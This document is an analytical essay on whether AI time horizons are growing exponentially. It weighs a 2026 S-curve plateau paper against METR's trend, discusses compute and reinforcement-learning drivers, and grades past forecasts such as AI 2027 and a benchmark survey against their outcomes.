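*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argues that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. The paper uses 15 models, each the best when it was released, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025.

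They first fitted a single S-curve. Its inflection point, where the horizon gains the most hours per month, fell on 6 June 2025, so on this curve growth had already peaked when they published the paper in February 2026.

Their main model splits a horizon into two components:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The base component represents what a model can do without reasoning, and the reasoning component represents the improvement from reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. Because the components multiply, rapid gains in reasoning can keep the horizon growing after the base has levelled off, until reasoning levels off too. If the base levelled off at 30 minutes and reasoning could multiply that by at most eight, the horizon would stop at four hours.

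Ge and colleagues estimated inflection points of 21 November 2024 for the base curve and 6 June 2026 for the reasoning curve. Their combined forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then levels off, unless another breakthrough starts a new curve.

They compared the fits by mean squared error, which is the average of the squared differences between the predicted and measured horizons. Its square root gives a typical error in minutes:

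| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two components, both S-curves | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two components, both flexible curves | 512 | 23 minutes |
| Two components, both exponential | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

The single S-curve has a built-in advantage because Ge and colleagues chose it to minimise squared errors in minutes, while METR's line minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Squared errors in minutes also give most of the weight to recent models, because their horizons are longer. Missing a 150-minute horizon by 10% adds 225 to the total, while predicting 10 minutes for a five-minute horizon, a 100% error, adds only 25.

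Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. They present the plateau as a plausible alternative to METR's trend and don't claim to have disproved that trend. A later version, for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, has the firmer title *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

### How the plateau forecast has held up

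The single S-curve failed almost immediately. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which for this one was 6 June 2025, so the time horizon it predicted could at most double after that date. GPT-5 came out two months later with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks, which implies a ceiling of at most about 4.6 hours. On the revised tasks, GPT-5's horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes, which implies a ceiling of at most about 7 hours.

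Claude Opus 4.5 had already reached 4.8 hours on the original tasks, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours on the revised ones. METR had published its first result for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but the paper's data end with a model released five days before Opus 4.5.

The S-curve also implies that doubling times should have lengthened, because the percentage growth rate at the inflection point is half what it was at the start. But the measured doubling times since 2024 have been shorter than the long-run average.

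The two-component forecast is harder to judge because it departs from METR's trend only after July 2026. After its inflection point in June, the reasoning component could at most double. If the base had mostly levelled off by then, the best horizon could only about double from its June level. At METR's recent pace, models would have reached that limit in late September.

There is no clear sign of such a plateau. The update by Kinniment and colleagues includes models released up to the autumn and gives a doubling time of about 110 days, and OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October. But both figures also cover months before July, so a recent slowdown might not show up in them. Naam also found that the 80% horizon in OpenAI's own work grew slowly from June to October. The evidence is against the plateau, but another six months of measurements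 would make this much clearer.

The general idea behind the forecast may still be right. Progress can look smoothly exponential because companies keep finding new methods as the old ones run out. Continued growth doesn't refute this idea, since one could always add a third component. For the idea to be a useful forecast, someone would have to say in advance what the next component is, or when the lack of one should slow progress.

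### What has to keep growing

A curve fitted to release dates doesn't show why models improve. Forecasts based on inputs start with the causes: computing power, better training methods, and the people or AI systems that develop those methods.

Suppose the horizon rises in proportion to computing power multiplied by the efficiency of training methods. If computing power grows fourfold a year and efficiency grows 2.5-fold, the horizon grows tenfold, which is about the recent pace. If growth in computing power fell to twofold a year, the horizon would grow only fivefold, and its doubling time would rise from 110 days to 157. The slowdown could be worse, because researchers also need computing power for the experiments that improve training efficiency.

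In early 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) also estimates, with very wide uncertainty, that no leading company had since done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. If that's right, the rapid progress of 2025 didn't depend on ever-larger individual training runs.

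Reinforcement learning probably explains much of that progress. A company can increase the compute it uses for reinforcement learning much faster than its total compute while reinforcement learning is a small share of the total. In a hypothetical example, reinforcement learning starts at 5% of training compute and grows tenfold a year, while the total grows fourfold. Its share rises to 12.5%, 31% and then 78% over the first three years. In the fourth year it would need nearly twice the company's total training compute, so its growth has to slow.

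This is a good argument that the recent pace could be temporary, but we can't tell when the pace will change without knowing the shares inside AI companies. Companies may also learn to use reinforcement learning more efficiently. Gains might slow earlier in choosing research directions than in programming, where success is easier to check.

AI-assisted research could instead speed up progress. If it gradually doubled the pace over one year, the average pace that year would be 1.5 times the starting pace, and horizons would grow about 31-fold instead of tenfold.

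In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) think something like this is now happening. They infer from METR's assessment of the doubled pace at Anthropic that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speedup by November 2026 was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model.

The group now expects that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will likely arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Most of its simpler methods point to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One of them gives a date before the end of 2027 even if research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments, improves no faster than it has recently.

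METR's assessment was the biggest influence on this change, so any weakness in that assessment also weakens the new forecast. If the pace of progress at Anthropic is only 1.3 times what it was, the low end of METR's range, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI has sped up progress there by a factor of only about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote quickly and may have made modelling errors.

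Capability trends also leave out some causes of delay. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, expected the milestones in *AI 2027* to take longer because of research bottlenecks, the commercial priorities of AI companies, and government intervention.

### How past forecasts turned out

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that forecasts of advanced AI are hard to calibrate because few have come due. Forecasts of benchmark scores come due much sooner. In a survey at the end of 2024, 421 people predicted the best scores a year later, and Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

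| Benchmark | Best score when the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, where 1 is a human expert's baseline | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 raised the SWE-bench score to 71.7% and the FrontierMath score to 24%, so some respondents had better information than others.

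On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected the score to keep climbing steeply until it neared saturation at about 90%. Epoch AI doubted that flawed tasks explained why scores fell short of the forecast, but it relied on estimates that OpenAI's audit later showed were too low. Epoch AI had also found that all the models it had ever run had together solved only 87% of the tasks. A forecast of 88% therefore required a single model to solve more tasks than all of those models combined, so the forecasters may have misjudged the benchmark more than the models.

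Forecasters expected Cybench scores to rise by 1.1 in log-odds, but the scores rose by 2.1. Some forecasters hadn't extended the existing trend and others thought AI companies would avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking, so neither mistake was about the shape of the curve.

Forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue. They predicted combined annualised revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure in the survey, but Epoch AI thinks revenue also grew much faster than people expected.

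*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made a similar mistake about SWE-bench Verified. It predicted that the top score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of that year, but the best model reached 74.5%. In log-odds, the actual gain was about a sixth of the predicted gain. AI Futures Project judged that, across all the scenario's numerical predictions, progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace, so a year's worth of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months.

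The grade for time horizons depends on which forecast we use. METR's 80% horizon grew at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the group's original graph, which contained an error, but at 1.04 times the pace of a corrected central path from the same forecasting model. The group is open about the mistake, but the difference between the two results shows why a forecast should come with exact numbers and a fixed grading method.

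That central path was about right in 2025 but was probably far too high for 2026. It put the 80% horizon at about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes in February. At METR's recent doubling time, that would grow to about 9 hours by 31 December. Even if the 80% horizon is 0.19 times the 50% horizon, as METR's best-predicting curve suggests, the year-end figure would be only about 18 hours. The path assumed that doublings would keep getting faster, an error that took more than a year to become obvious.

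Lifland and colleagues estimate, though, that AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of *AI 2027*, so the same scenario can predict progress that is too fast on one measure and too slow on another.

Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too cautious. On 14 January, Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend pointed to slightly under 20 hours, and Cotra added a little in case the recent pace was faster, which gave a doubling time of about 5.7 months.

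Opus 4.6 made that forecast look too low within weeks. It solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and four of them reliably. In March, Cotra raised the guess to over 100 hours on tasks like METR's. At a doubling time of 110 days, Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours would grow to 67 hours by 31 December, and Opus 4.6's 12 hours would grow to 95. These projections suggest that 24 hours was much too low and 100 was closer. Cotra had placed third in the survey of 421 people, so inexperience doesn't explain the low forecast.

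According to FutureSearch, the *AI 2027* forecasters also moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new METR results. Changing a forecast in response to evidence is sensible, but a shift of over a year in three months shows how uncertain these dates are.

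Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* made a forecast that comes due this month. It predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would have a 50% horizon of years to decades, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days, on software engineering tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The Bun port suggests the 50% prediction is plausible. To test the forecast properly, somebody would have to choose a set of very large projects in advance and count the failures as well as the successes.
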